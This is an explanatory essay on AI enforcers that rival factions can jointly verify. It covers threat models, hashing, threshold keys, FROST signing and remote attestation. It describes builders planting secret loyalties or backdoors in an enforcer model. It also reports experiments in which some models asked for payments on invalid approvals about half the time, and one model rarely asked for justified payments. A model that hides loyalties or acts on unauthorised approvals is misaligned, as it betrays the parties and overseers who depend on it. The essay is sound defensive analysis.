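# AI enforcers that rival factions can jointly verify: the technical requirements

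## What an AI enforcer is and what each faction must be able to check

An AI enforcer is an AI system that judges whether a party has broken a pact and can itself impose the consequence that the parties agreed on. The parties, here called factions, may be members of a ruling coalition, states under a treaty or competing firms. Any faction may try to cheat the others, including the one that built the system or runs its machines, so no faction can rely on another's assurance that the enforcer is sound. They need joint verification, a check that convinces every faction by its own means without requiring it to trust another.

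The appeal of an AI enforcer is clearest where no court stands above the parties. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that most dictators control too few resources to govern alone, so they agree to share power with notables. No independent authority can guarantee that the spoils are divided as agreed, because such an authority would be a check on the dictator himself. On their account, parties, committees and parliaments do make these arrangements steadier. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), reviewing work on authoritarian regimes, count an enforcement mechanism as part of any power-sharing deal, alongside the division of spoils. States have a similar problem. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites standard theories that nations struggle to avoid war indefinitely mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace. Firms need an enforcer less because they can sue, though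 a judgment may be worth little if it arrives after the money has left the country.

### Programs as promises

A program might bind a faction when a promise cannot, because the other side can read the program before relying on it. The idea comes from game theory and is usually illustrated with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two rational players defect and get 1 each. In a variant of the game, each player instead submits a program that reads the other's code before it moves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces such games from McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 to Tennenholtz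 in 2004. The simplest successful program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to a program that isn't an exact copy, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot is fragile because it requires an exact copy, so it defects against a cooperative program that differs by one space. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes these early constructions as brittle for that reason. Later designs replace the comparison with a proof. DupocBot, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, defects unless it finds a proof of limited length that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues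 showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough.

All this assumes that each side sees the whole program. In practice, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, people may be able to question a model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that shape its responses. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency raised the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, though their own aim is to keep AI agents from colluding against the protocols meant to oversee them. The experiments used small games with a fixed set of programs, so they support the claim that transparency increases cooperation but don't measure how large the effect would be for a real enforcer. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes another weakness of inspection, which is that someone may modify the code afterward.

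*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the web edition of a 2022 essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the idea from small programs to whole institutions. They claim that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to store a nuanced goal without loss and to run an institution that pursues it for millions of years. Error-correcting storage would keep the goal intact. In unclear cases, the institution would ask for a ruling from a fresh copy of its AI judge, with no memory of earlier cases that might have shifted its values. They also suggest that rivals who can live with a compromise could jointly design an AI that embodies it, then give that AI the power to enforce the terms.

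The three authors acknowledge that this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goal its makers intend. They expect a modest version to be solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing AI systems and so use slow, expensive methods. Rivals in a standoff lack that dominance. Storing an AI's goal perfectly also preserves any flaws in it.

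Leskelä doubts that inspection carries over well to trained AI systems, because they may be as opaque as human brains and because interpreting an agent's decisions does not verify what it will do in a particular bargain. She instead considers a central arbitrator that several agents build together, so that no single agent can secretly bias it. Her arbitrator mainly verifies commitments, but an enforcer also punishes, and one party may well have built it alone.

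### Three factions and a common reserve

Suppose three factions, A, B and C, keep a common reserve and agree on rules for spending it. Each may draw up to a fixed sum every quarter for purposes on an agreed list, and must file records of what it bought. An ordinary program could enforce the spending limit, but deciding whether a payment to a shipping company counts as famine relief takes judgement, so the factions use an AI model for that. The model reads the ledger and the filed records, judges whether a faction has broken the rules, and can freeze that faction's accounts and its access credentials (the passwords and keys that open the reserve's systems). The bank that holds the reserve obeys a freeze order only if it carries the enforcer's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make. A built the model, B hosts the machines, and C controls neither, though it owns a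 share of the reserve.

The possible attackers are these:

- Any faction can file forged records, or hide text in a document in the hope of steering the model that reads it. It can also jam communications so that the enforcer never receives the others' messages, a tactic that Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*.
- The builder, A, can train the model to favour A while it appears neutral. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) rates leaders inside AI projects as the likeliest source of such secret loyalties, and expects detection to be hardest where the builder is technically well ahead of its overseers.
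- The host, B, can load a different model, withhold records, or pull the plug. B also stands between the enforcer and everyone else. Sun and colleagues note that a go-between who vouches for other parties' software can take bribes to misreport it at no risk, since no single participant can produce evidence of the cheating.
- The chip maker has no seat in the pact, but its chips sign the statements about which software a machine has loaded. A maker that cheats, or that a government compels, could vouch for software that is not there.
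- Two factions together can do more than either alone. If A and B combine, the builder and the host are one opponent and C faces it by itself. Leskelä's reassurance about jointly built systems covers a single cheat and does not reach this case.

### Two ways to fail

The enforcer can fail by doing something the factions did not agree to, such as freezing C's accounts after a lawful purchase, or by not acting when it should, such as when A empties the reserve. The second failure may be enough for a faction that wants to cheat, and it is often easier to cause. For example, B needs no skill in AI to switch off a machine.

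Preventing one failure tends to make the other more likely. If every freeze needs the approval of all three factions, nobody can wrongly freeze C without its consent, but a guilty A can refuse to approve its own punishment. If the enforcer acts alone, A loses that veto, but a mistaken judgment takes effect at once. Under a two-out-of-three rule, no single faction can block or force a freeze, but any two together can do either.

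Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, address both failures in a related problem, binding AI agents that make payments and book services for people. They argue that text cannot make an agent comply. Their agent works inside a sandbox, the Airlock, which executes an action only if the agent supplies a proof that the action keeps the contract. A small program checks the proof. The paper proves two guarantees, roughly as follows. Commitment means that the clauses hold at every instant, whatever the agent tries. Completion means that the contract ends as the parties agreed. The Airlock releases the payment when the agent proves the work complete, and automatically refunds the money if the deadline comes first.

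In that design, open software that both sides can check restrains the AI. In the reserve example the AI is the judge, and nobody can check its billions of weights in the same way. Ciliberto and colleagues address this problem for clauses that need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties fix a model and its instructions at signing and agree to treat its verdict as the truth, which ends disputes by definition. But if A built the model, C has agreed in advance to accept A's bias as the truth. The Airlock's host can also still switch it off, because verifying what a machine runs does not keep it running.

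Catching a failure afterwards may not help much. If A can empty the reserve in one transfer, the threat of having the account frozen a month later won't deter it. Sun and colleagues distinguish commitments that use cryptographic proofs to guarantee integrity from "optimistic" ones, in which the parties monitor each other and punish any cheating they find. Optimistic schemes are cheaper and were more common when the paper was written, but they fail when cheating once can gain more than the penalty takes away. Sun and colleagues mention incidents with losses of $20 million.

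### The chain of claims

Before C relies on the enforcer, it needs grounds for seven claims, and so do A and B.

| Claim | How someone could falsify it | Who could most easily do so |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are the agreed text | Load an earlier draft, or one with an altered clause | B |
| The model follows the rules | Train it to excuse A's overspending | A |
| The weights and code running are the agreed ones | Swap the model once the others have gone home | B |
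| The hardware is genuine | Use a doctored chip that issues false statements about its software | B with the chip maker |
| The evidence is true | Forge invoices, or drop records on the way in | Any faction, B above all |
| Changes need joint consent | Slip an exemption into a routine update | A and B |
| No single faction can stop it | Cut the power, or block orders to the bank | B |

The claims depend on one another. C learns which weights are running from a statement that a chip signs, so it can trust the software no more than it trusts the hardware. A strong protection in one place can also make a fault elsewhere worse. Suppose C confirms everything except how the model behaves, and A has trained the model to ignore A's withdrawals. The other protections then prevent C from replacing the model or switching it off. Or suppose the model behaves as intended and the machines are genuine,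 but B discards C's receipts before the model reads them. The enforcer then applies the agreed rules correctly to a false record and freezes C.

If C were 95 per cent sure of each of the seven claims, and its doubts were independent, it would be about 70 per cent sure of all seven together (0.95 to the seventh power). Even this rough figure is too optimistic, because an attacker would look for the weakest claim.

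The factions also start with different knowledge. A knows how it trained the model and B can inspect its own machines, so each needs to check the other's part. C has to check both. A procedure that satisfies A and B is not joint verification if C still has to take their word for the results.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

Some links in the chain depend on whether two files are the same, and good tools exist for checking that. A model's weights are one such file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Nobody can find a spending rule by reading those numbers, but C can still check that its file matches the one A and B have.

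It does so with a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The common formula SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every computer, and changing the last digit of one weight flips about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash; the best general method would take around 2^128 attempts. Otherwise A, which prepares the file, could make an honest model and a rigged one with matching hashes, show inspectors the honest one and install the other.

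The three factions could therefore meet, each with its own computer, and hash everything that shapes the enforcer's behaviour: the weights, the code, the text of the rules, the standing instructions to the model and the settings under which it runs. They then hash a list of these hashes, which gives a single 64-character string for the whole package. Comparing this string is in effect CliqueBot's test of exact equality, and any faction can now do it remotely. But a faction can hash only a file it holds. A may want to keep the weights to itself, for commercial reasons or because a rival with a private copy could search it for inputs that fool the enforcer. Then C has to trust A's claim about which weights produced the hash.

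A digital signature shows that a party has approved a particular file. The signer holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the document's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this document. The signature can't be copied to another document, because changing even a comma makes the check fail. If the machines load only packages with valid signatures from A, B and C, an update by A alone will not start, because the new package has a different hash and the old signatures no longer match. This protection depends on the machine checking the signatures correctly, so the factions must also be able to verify its hardware.

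Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe. A backdoored model, which has hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, can be hashed like any other, and all three factions can sign it in good faith. Old signatures also stay valid. If the factions sign a new version of the rules to close a loophole, B could reinstall last year's package, which still has three genuine signatures, unless the machine keeps a version counter that B cannot turn back. A signature also shows only that someone used the key. The bank freezes C's accounts when an order bears the enforcer's signature, so anyone who copies the enforcer's private key can freeze them without using the model. In the simplest arrangement, that key sits on a machine in B's building.

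## Keys that no faction can use alone

C needs the enforcer's private key to be one that works only when several factions cooperate, and preferably one that no faction has ever held in full. A stronger safe for the key would not reassure C, since B would own the safe too.

Ordinary locks can force people to cooperate, but this can take an impractical number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need at least 462 locks, because eleven people can form 462 groups of five, and each group needs its own lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses school algebra instead of locks.

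### Splitting a secret

Suppose a dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each faction a different point on the line. Any two factions can redraw the line and read off the secret, but one faction can't, because a single point doesn't determine a line.

For example, suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, so the height of the line at position x is 7 + 3x. A receives the height at position 1, which is 10. B receives the height at position 2, which is 13, and C receives the height at position 3, which is 16. If A and B meet, they see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they go back one step from A's 10 to position 0 and find the secret, 7. A and C see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step. B and C go back two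 steps from B's 13 and also find 7.

A alone learns nothing. It knows that the line passes through 10 at position 1, but a secret of 0 would fit that with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Each fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 are equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help A, because its share holds no information about the secret. (The wrapping matters here. With ordinary numbers and a positive slope, A would at least know that the secret was below 10.)

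Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits. To require three shares instead of two, the dealer draws a parabola, which three points determine. Higher thresholds need curves of higher degree. A t-of-n threshold key is split into n shares and can be used with any t of them, but no fewer.

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques with a secret key. Each executive carries a share on a magnetic card, and a signing device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between cheques the device holds no secret, so nobody needs to guard it. But it holds the whole key during each signing, so if the device belongs to B, B needs only one signing to copy the key. The dealer is also a problem, because whoever drew the line knows the secret.

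### Making a key that nobody has seen

The factions can do without a dealer if each of them acts as one. This is distributed key generation, and it relies on the fact that the sum of several lines is also a line. Each faction secretly draws its own line and sends every other faction the height at that faction's position. Each then adds up the three numbers it has. Modulo 17, it might go like this:

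| Line drawn by | Formula | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 5x | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 4 + 9x | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 1 + 6x | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The factions end up with the same shares of the same secret as before, but nobody has calculated the secret, 7. A knows its own 2 and one point on each of the other two lines, which gives it no information about where those lines start.

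A dishonest faction could send a number that doesn't lie on its line, so that the shares later fail to fit together. To prevent this, each faction publishes a disguised version of its line by raising a fixed public number to the power of each secret coefficient. If the numbers are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover the coefficients, but recipients can still check that what they received matches what the sender published. Multiplying the three disguised starting values gives the public key, which goes to the bank. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, traces the design to Torben Pedersen and reports that every threshold key system in use for verifiable elections follows it.

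They also show that a small omission can make the key generation insecure. Suppose three trustees create a key that should need all three shares, and two of them are dishonest. One dishonest trustee waits until the other two have published their values. It then makes its own key pair, divides the public key by both of those values, and submits the result as its contribution. When everyone multiplies the three values together, they get the cheat's public key. The cheat doesn't know the secret behind the value it submitted, but only the honest trustee is checking, and the cheat can invent numbers that pass that one check. The honest trustee sees a normal run and accepts a key that its opponent controls alone.

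The attack fails under Pedersen's assumption that most participants are honest. A 2013 paper overlooked the attack and claimed security for any threshold. The security argument for the voting system Belenios relied on that paper, and the attack fails there only because the software also makes each trustee prove that it knows its final share. In the reserve, the flaw would hurt the faction that had insisted on unanimity to protect itself from the other two. An easy fix is for every faction either to prove that it knows the secret behind each value it publishes or to commit to its values before seeing anyone else's.

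### Signing without assembling the key

The factions must then sign without rebuilding the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a way to do so. To make a Schnorr signature, the signer draws a random number to use once, called a nonce, and computes a challenge, which is a hash of the message and some public values. The main part of the signature is the nonce plus the challenge times the secret key. Because this requires only addition and multiplication by a public number, each holder of a key share can compute part of it.

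FROST takes two rounds:

1. Each participating signer draws two fresh nonces and publishes them in disguised form. A coordinator, which may be any machine, collects them.
2. The coordinator sends out the message and the full list of disguised nonces. Each signer computes the challenge, and also a binding factor that ties its nonces to this message and this set of signers, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. It then returns a partial signature made with its own share, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

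The toy numbers show why the parts add up, if we leave out the binding factor. Suppose A and B sign, the challenge is 5, and their nonces are 4 and 6. The secret is twice A's share minus B's (2 × 10 − 13 = 7), so A's share has a weight of 2 and B's a weight of −1. A returns 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104, which is 2 modulo 17. B returns 6 − 5 × 13 = −59, which is 9. The sum is 11. Signing with the whole key and the combined nonce 10 also gives 11 (10 + 5 × 7 = 45), but when A and B sign this way, the key, 7, never exists on any machine.

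Reusing a nonce can reveal a signer's share. If A used 4 again in a later signing with B, this time with the challenge 6, it would return 5. Anyone who saw both answers could subtract them, getting 3, and would know that 3 is twice A's share modulo 17, so the share is 10. For this reason, Connolly and colleagues require every signer to mix fresh randomness into each nonce.

The bank needs no special software, because the result looks just like a signature from a single key. But after a wrongful freeze, C couldn't tell from the signature whether A or B had approved it. Three separate signatures, like those on the software package, would show who had, so the factions should at least keep the partial signatures on record. If B runs the coordinator, B can stall a signing but cannot forge a signature, and the specification allows the signers to work without a single coordinator. Key generation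 is out of the specification's scope, apart from an appendix that uses a trusted dealer, so the factions would have to add the dealerless method themselves.

### Choosing t and n

Suppose the key must withstand c holders who collude and f holders who are absent. The colluders have c shares between them, so the threshold t must be more than c. When f holders are absent, n − f shares remain, so t can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least c + f + 1.

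With one colluder and one absentee, three shares are enough, and the threshold is two. With two colluders and one absentee, the factions need at least four shares. Three equal shares cannot work because the threshold would have to be at least three to stop the colluders and at most two to allow for the absentee. Better cryptography cannot remove this limit, because if B and C can sign when A is unreachable, they can also sign when nobody has told A.

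A holder who refuses to sign has the same effect as one who is absent. If the same c holders might either collude or refuse to sign, then f is at least c, and n must be at least 2c + 1. Shamir recommends this arrangement, with n equal to 2t − 1, for robust key storage. Protecting against two such holders requires five shares and a threshold of three.

Shares can also be lost by accident. Suppose each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its share over the life of the pact. A 3-of-3 key fails if anyone loses a share, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. A 2-of-3 key fails only if at least two holders lose theirs, a 0.7 per cent chance. As a compromise, each faction can keep one share of a 3-of-3 key but split that share 2-of-3 among its own custodians. If each custodian faces the same 5 per cent risk, a faction has a 0.7 per cent chance of losing its share,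 and the chance that at least one of the three factions does so is 2.2 per cent.

| Rule | Who together can misuse the key | Who can block it | Chance of losing it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | All three factions | Any one faction | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | Any two factions | Any two factions | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3, each share split 2-of-3 inside the faction | All three factions | Any one faction | 2.2% |
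| 3-of-4, with a fourth holder | Any three holders | Any two holders | 1.4% |

Under a 2-of-3 rule, A and B can use the key together without C's consent. If all three factions must sign, splitting each faction's share among several custodians prevents most accidental losses from disabling the key. However, A can still refuse to sign its own punishment, and two bribed custodians can hand over C's share without C's leaders knowing. The 3-of-4 rule withstands two colluders and one absentee, as the formula requires, provided that the fourth holder isn't secretly allied with A. The percentages also assume that losses are independent, but a coup or a war could remove all of one faction's custodians at once.

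### Precedents

Nuclear forces have long followed a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone. American missile crews turn two keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. From the 1960s the United States also fitted coded locks to weapons it kept in Europe, so that they won't arm without a code that their guards don't have. The guards' position is the closest to B's, since they hold a weapon they can't use, though they could still hide or wreck it.

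A civilian example is the master key of the internet's domain name system, which turns names into network addresses. The key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware at two American sites. Several times a year, officers from around the world gather for a filmed ceremony, and the hardware signs with the key only if at least three of the seven officers assigned to the site present their credentials.

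None of these arrangements divides a key among enemies. Missile officers serve the same government, and the people at a key ceremony all want the internet to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses closer proposals, in which a large AI training run could start only after every party to an agreement had signed for it, and compares them to the two-person rule. Ansari rates these proposals "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility grades. Nobody has built a prototype, and one open question is what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer.

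The International Association for Cryptologic Research recently could not obtain an election result because one trustee lost his key. The association had scheduled voting for seven posts from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held one of the keys needed to decrypt the tally. All three keys were required so that no two trustees could read votes in secret. The election committee called the loss an honest mistake and said that obtaining the result was technically impossible, in a statement that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. According to heise online's *WTF*, the trustee resigned from that role, and the association immediately started a new vote with a written procedure for handling keys and a threshold of two out of three.

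The lower threshold gives up the protection that the association originally wanted. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), one reader asked whether any two trustees could now collude, and another confirmed that they could and proposed three out of five. The formula also gives three out of five for two colluders and two absentees. An association can hold its election again a month later, but a reserve stays locked permanently if its only spending key is lost.

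Trustees can also be independent in name only. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which ordinary citizens acted as trustees. They used devices that somebody else had supplied with the software already installed. The election administrator kept these devices in safes that he or she controlled, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Swiss Post, which runs online voting in Switzerland, keeps its four keys on four different operating systems, but all the teams in charge seem to answer to Swiss Post. An organiser has a good reason to keep copies, since people will blame it if a trustee loses a key, and B could offer the same excuse. C's share therefore protects C only if C generates it on its own device, with software that C obtained and checked for itself.

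### What the keys should govern

The factions shouldn't use the same rule for every power, because a rule that suits launching the enforcer may be dangerous for switching it off. For each power, they have to decide whether a wrongful use or a wrongful block would do more harm.

Starting the enforcer can safely require all three factions, because a refusal leaves everyone where they were before. Freezing an account cannot require all three, because the guilty faction would refuse. A better rule makes the enforcer the fourth holder in the 3-of-4 scheme. The enforcer can then freeze A's accounts if B and C agree, but A and B cannot freeze C's accounts without the enforcer. All three factions together can still act if the enforcer breaks down. Shamir's scheme also allows unequal weights. If the enforcer held two of five shares, with a threshold of three, it would need only one faction's agreement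 and could act faster. But A could then freeze C's accounts on its own if it had rigged the model it built.

Even with four equal shares, a coalition of A and B, the one C fears most, is still dangerous. A built the model and B hosts it, so if the model secretly favours A, or if B can copy the enforcer's share from the machine, A and B have the three signatures they need. The machine should receive that share only after it has proved that it is running the agreed package.

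If any one faction could pause the enforcer, A could pause it and then empty the reserve. If a pause needed all three factions, A could block the others from stopping a malfunctioning enforcer whenever the malfunction favored A. One solution is to let any faction call a short pause, during which the bank also stops all payments, including that faction's own, except for a small agreed allowance.

Shutting down the enforcer is hard to verify because a faction can prove that it holds a key share but can't easily prove that it has destroyed one. Under a 2-of-3 rule, A and B could both announce that they had deleted their shares, keep copies, and go on signing. Benaloh and colleagues suggest keeping the shares inside secure hardware that issues a signed statement when it erases them. The bank can also refuse the old public key after an agreed date.

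If a faction leaves but the pact continues, or if a thief may have copied a share, the others can replace the shares without changing the key. They add a random line that starts at zero. Modulo 17, adding 5x turns the shares 10, 13 and 16 into 15, 6 and 14, and the secret is still 7. A thief who took A's old share and later gets B's new one will compute 14 instead of 7. But if A and B both keep their old shares, they can still combine them to recover the secret, so refreshing protects against slow theft but does little against two factions that planned ahead.

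Releasing money works like escrow, where a third party holds a payment until the conditions are met. A payment from the reserve might need signatures from the faction requesting it, one other faction and the enforcer. The enforcer then checks each payment before it leaves, so the money doesn't have to be recovered afterward. This addresses the worry that a single large transfer would make any later punishment pointless. The drawback is that the enforcer becomes a bottleneck for ordinary business.

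When a licence expires, access ends unless someone renews it. Several proposals would make AI chips depend on a signed licence that the authorities must renew regularly. Ansari describes one from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip whose licence has lapsed falls back to 1 per cent of its performance, and others in which all or most of a set of governments must approve renewal. He finds that the technology still needs research and that the political obstacles are greater, since many states would not accept a foreign power that could switch off their machines. For the reserve, the enforcer could issue each faction a credential that lasts thirty days. To punish A, it would not renew A's credential, so there would be no freeze order for B to intercept. If B cut the power, every credential would lapse, including B's. This threat works only on a faction that needs the reserve,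 and one with savings elsewhere could wait.

### Changing the rules

Any lasting pact will need amendments, and the amendment rule is the easiest place to hide a takeover. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) addresses this problem for AI chips that would carry a second, protected processor to enforce internationally agreed rules. In its basic design, every member of a fixed set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each change. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

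An expiry date keeps B from reinstalling last year's signed rules, because expired rules stop working, as long as the machine has a clock that B can't set back. Without an expiry date, a party could also gain an advantage by waiting to install a stricter rule until the others have done so, because for a while it would be the only one able to break that rule.

Unanimity protects every approver from a hostile change, but a new safety rule then passes only if all of them think the risk is serious, so the approver least worried about risk sets the standard for everyone. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows decisions. Aarne and Petrie consider supermajorities instead, where k of n votes suffice. A state then needs more than n − k votes to block a change by itself. Without them, the others can write rules that target it, for instance by slowing a type of chip that only it uses. Aarne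 and Petrie expect major powers to demand enough votes for a veto, which brings back unanimity among those powers. Weaker states might share one approver's seat as a bloc.

The extension rule is also hard to design. If the rules expired whenever talks failed, any approver could threaten to let all the chips stop working. An approver that had bypassed the controls on its own chips would gain most, because its refusal would disable only everyone else's. If a single signature could extend the old rules, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the looser one for a hidden data centre, whose chips would have no way to detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority prevents this, but with three approvers, any two could then refuse the extension together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device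 that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

The value of a veto depends on what happens after a faction uses it. Suppose each faction may normally draw 10 million a quarter from the reserve, but only 4 million if the rules expire. Faction C relies entirely on the reserve, so it would lose more than half its income. Faction A has other income and would barely be affected. A can therefore block a harmless amendment until C gives it something in return, even though both have the same veto. A fallback of 9 million would leave A with little leverage, but it would also remove most of the pressure on the factions to agree.

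Aarne and Petrie call such a fallback a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because it guarantees a minimum that no later majority can take away. It would make supermajority voting easier to accept, since a state that disliked a new rule could drop to the baseline. They think a baseline would be very hard to build into early chips. They also discuss rules that limit future rules. The simplest is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. A ratchet would help prevent a growing tyranny, but it would also prevent anyone from closing a newly discovered loophole. A clause forbidding future rules that favour one party would be more useful, but nobody knows how to state it precisely enough for a machine to enforce.

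### What a quorum cannot control

The keys determine who can authorise an action, but not whether the model requests the right actions. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports the closest experiment to this. Language models were given artificial office tasks, such as deciding whether to pay an expense claim. The model saw a message saying that somebody had approved the claim, but it could not see the true record. It could request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the model, one with a real approval and one with a false approval. A separate program, the gate, made the payment only if the request came with valid, recent signatures for that exact action from enough different signers.

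The researchers define an authority cut as the smallest number of corrupt signers who can produce a valid approval for a false claim. The cut is 1 where a single signature suffices, and 2 under a 2-of-3 rule or a rule that requires two named signers. Their test of the threshold used 80 tasks and 960 calls to one model, Llama 4 Maverick. No false claim led to a payment when there were fewer corrupt signers than the cut, but every false claim did once their number reached it. Genuine claims went through every time.

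These figures show less than they seem to. The team tested only models that had behaved as expected in a pilot, which excluded Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super even though their answers were in the right format. The 100 per cent result also follows from the set-up, because two corrupt signers can produce a valid approval, the gate can't check whether the claim is true, and nothing the model is shown distinguishes a false claim from a true one. If A and B falsely state that C has broken the rules, their signatures will still be valid.

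In a separate study with 48 tasks, the models received invalid approvals. Nemotron requested the payment anyway in 52.1 per cent of trials and Llama in 54.2 per cent, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8 per cent and Claude never did. The gate blocked all these requests, as its design guaranteed. This is good evidence for putting a simple checking program between an AI system and the money, though the guarantee holds only if every payment must pass through the gate. The results are also evidence against relying on a model to follow a signing rule just because it has read it.

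A model may also fail to act when it should. In an earlier test of signing rules, Claude requested only 0.8 per cent of the justified payments under a 2-of-3 rule. A gate can stop a model from making an unjustified payment, but it can't make the model act. In the case of the reserve, the same model might never request a freeze order while A emptied the account, even if B and C were ready to sign it. Under the 3-of-4 rule, B and C would then be one signature short, and only A could supply it.

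## Proving which weights and code are running

Under the 3-of-4 rule, the enforcer's machine should receive its key share only after it has proved that it is running the package the factions signed. The proof has to come from a part of the machine that B's software cannot access, because otherwise B could install a program that reports the agreed software hash and then runs something else. A visit by C to B's building isn't enough either, because B could change the software after the visitors leave.

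Processor makers sell chips that can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the program and its memory from whoever operates the machine. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it loaded there. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version, in which the TEE protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives, and it detects attempts by that software to alter the contents.

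### One attestation, step by step

1. B starts the virtual machine. A small separate processor on the AMD chip hashes each block of memory as it loads. Each new hash also covers the previous hash and the block's address, so the final value changes if anyone alters one byte or loads the same blocks in a different order. This final value is the measurement.
2. C sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
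3. The virtual machine passes the number to the small processor through an encrypted channel. That processor writes a report of about a kilobyte, containing the measurement, C's number, the security settings and the versions of the chip's own low-level software (its firmware), and signs it.
4. C checks the signature. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for this particular chip. C should keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because B could otherwise slip it a false one over the network.
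5. C checks the contents. The measurement must equal the agreed value, the random number must be the one C just sent, debugging must be off, and the firmware must be recent enough to lack known holes.

Without the random number, B could record a valid report, change the software and replay the recording whenever C asked. B can still withhold a report, so the factions have to treat a missing report as a failed check.

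C would normally discover a wrong measurement only after the wrong software had started. AMD therefore lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance, and the chip refuses to launch anything else. B could leave out this signed block, but the report would then lack the fingerprint of the owner's key.

### From the processor to the weights

The measurement covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system, its initial files and the settings. It leaves out whatever the virtual machine later reads from a disk or a network, which would normally include the 140 gigabytes of weights, so the measured software has to hash the weights itself. AMD's report reserves 64 bytes for the virtual machine's own data. The enforcer's program can make the same list of hashes that the factions made for the package, hash that list together with C's random number, and put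 the result into those 64 bytes. C receives the list separately, hashes it with the same random number, and checks that the results match. C can trust the list because the measurement identifies the program that wrote it.

Duddu and He (2026) build a similar system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, for parties who want one model to answer questions about their private data on a server that none of them trusts. It hashes the weights once, at start-up, and signs the hash together with the verifier's random number. An ordinary processor core hashes roughly 2 gigabytes a second, so 140 gigabytes would take a little over a minute. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving this work to the graphics processors and tying the result to Intel's attestation.

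Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for a large model, so they need attestation too. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each one at the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how NVIDIA's H100 uses this key. Software inside the protected virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The software checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. The processor and the GPU then encrypt the traffic between them. If the agreed package contains this checking software and refuses to run on a GPU that fails, C's check of the processor covers the GPU as well.

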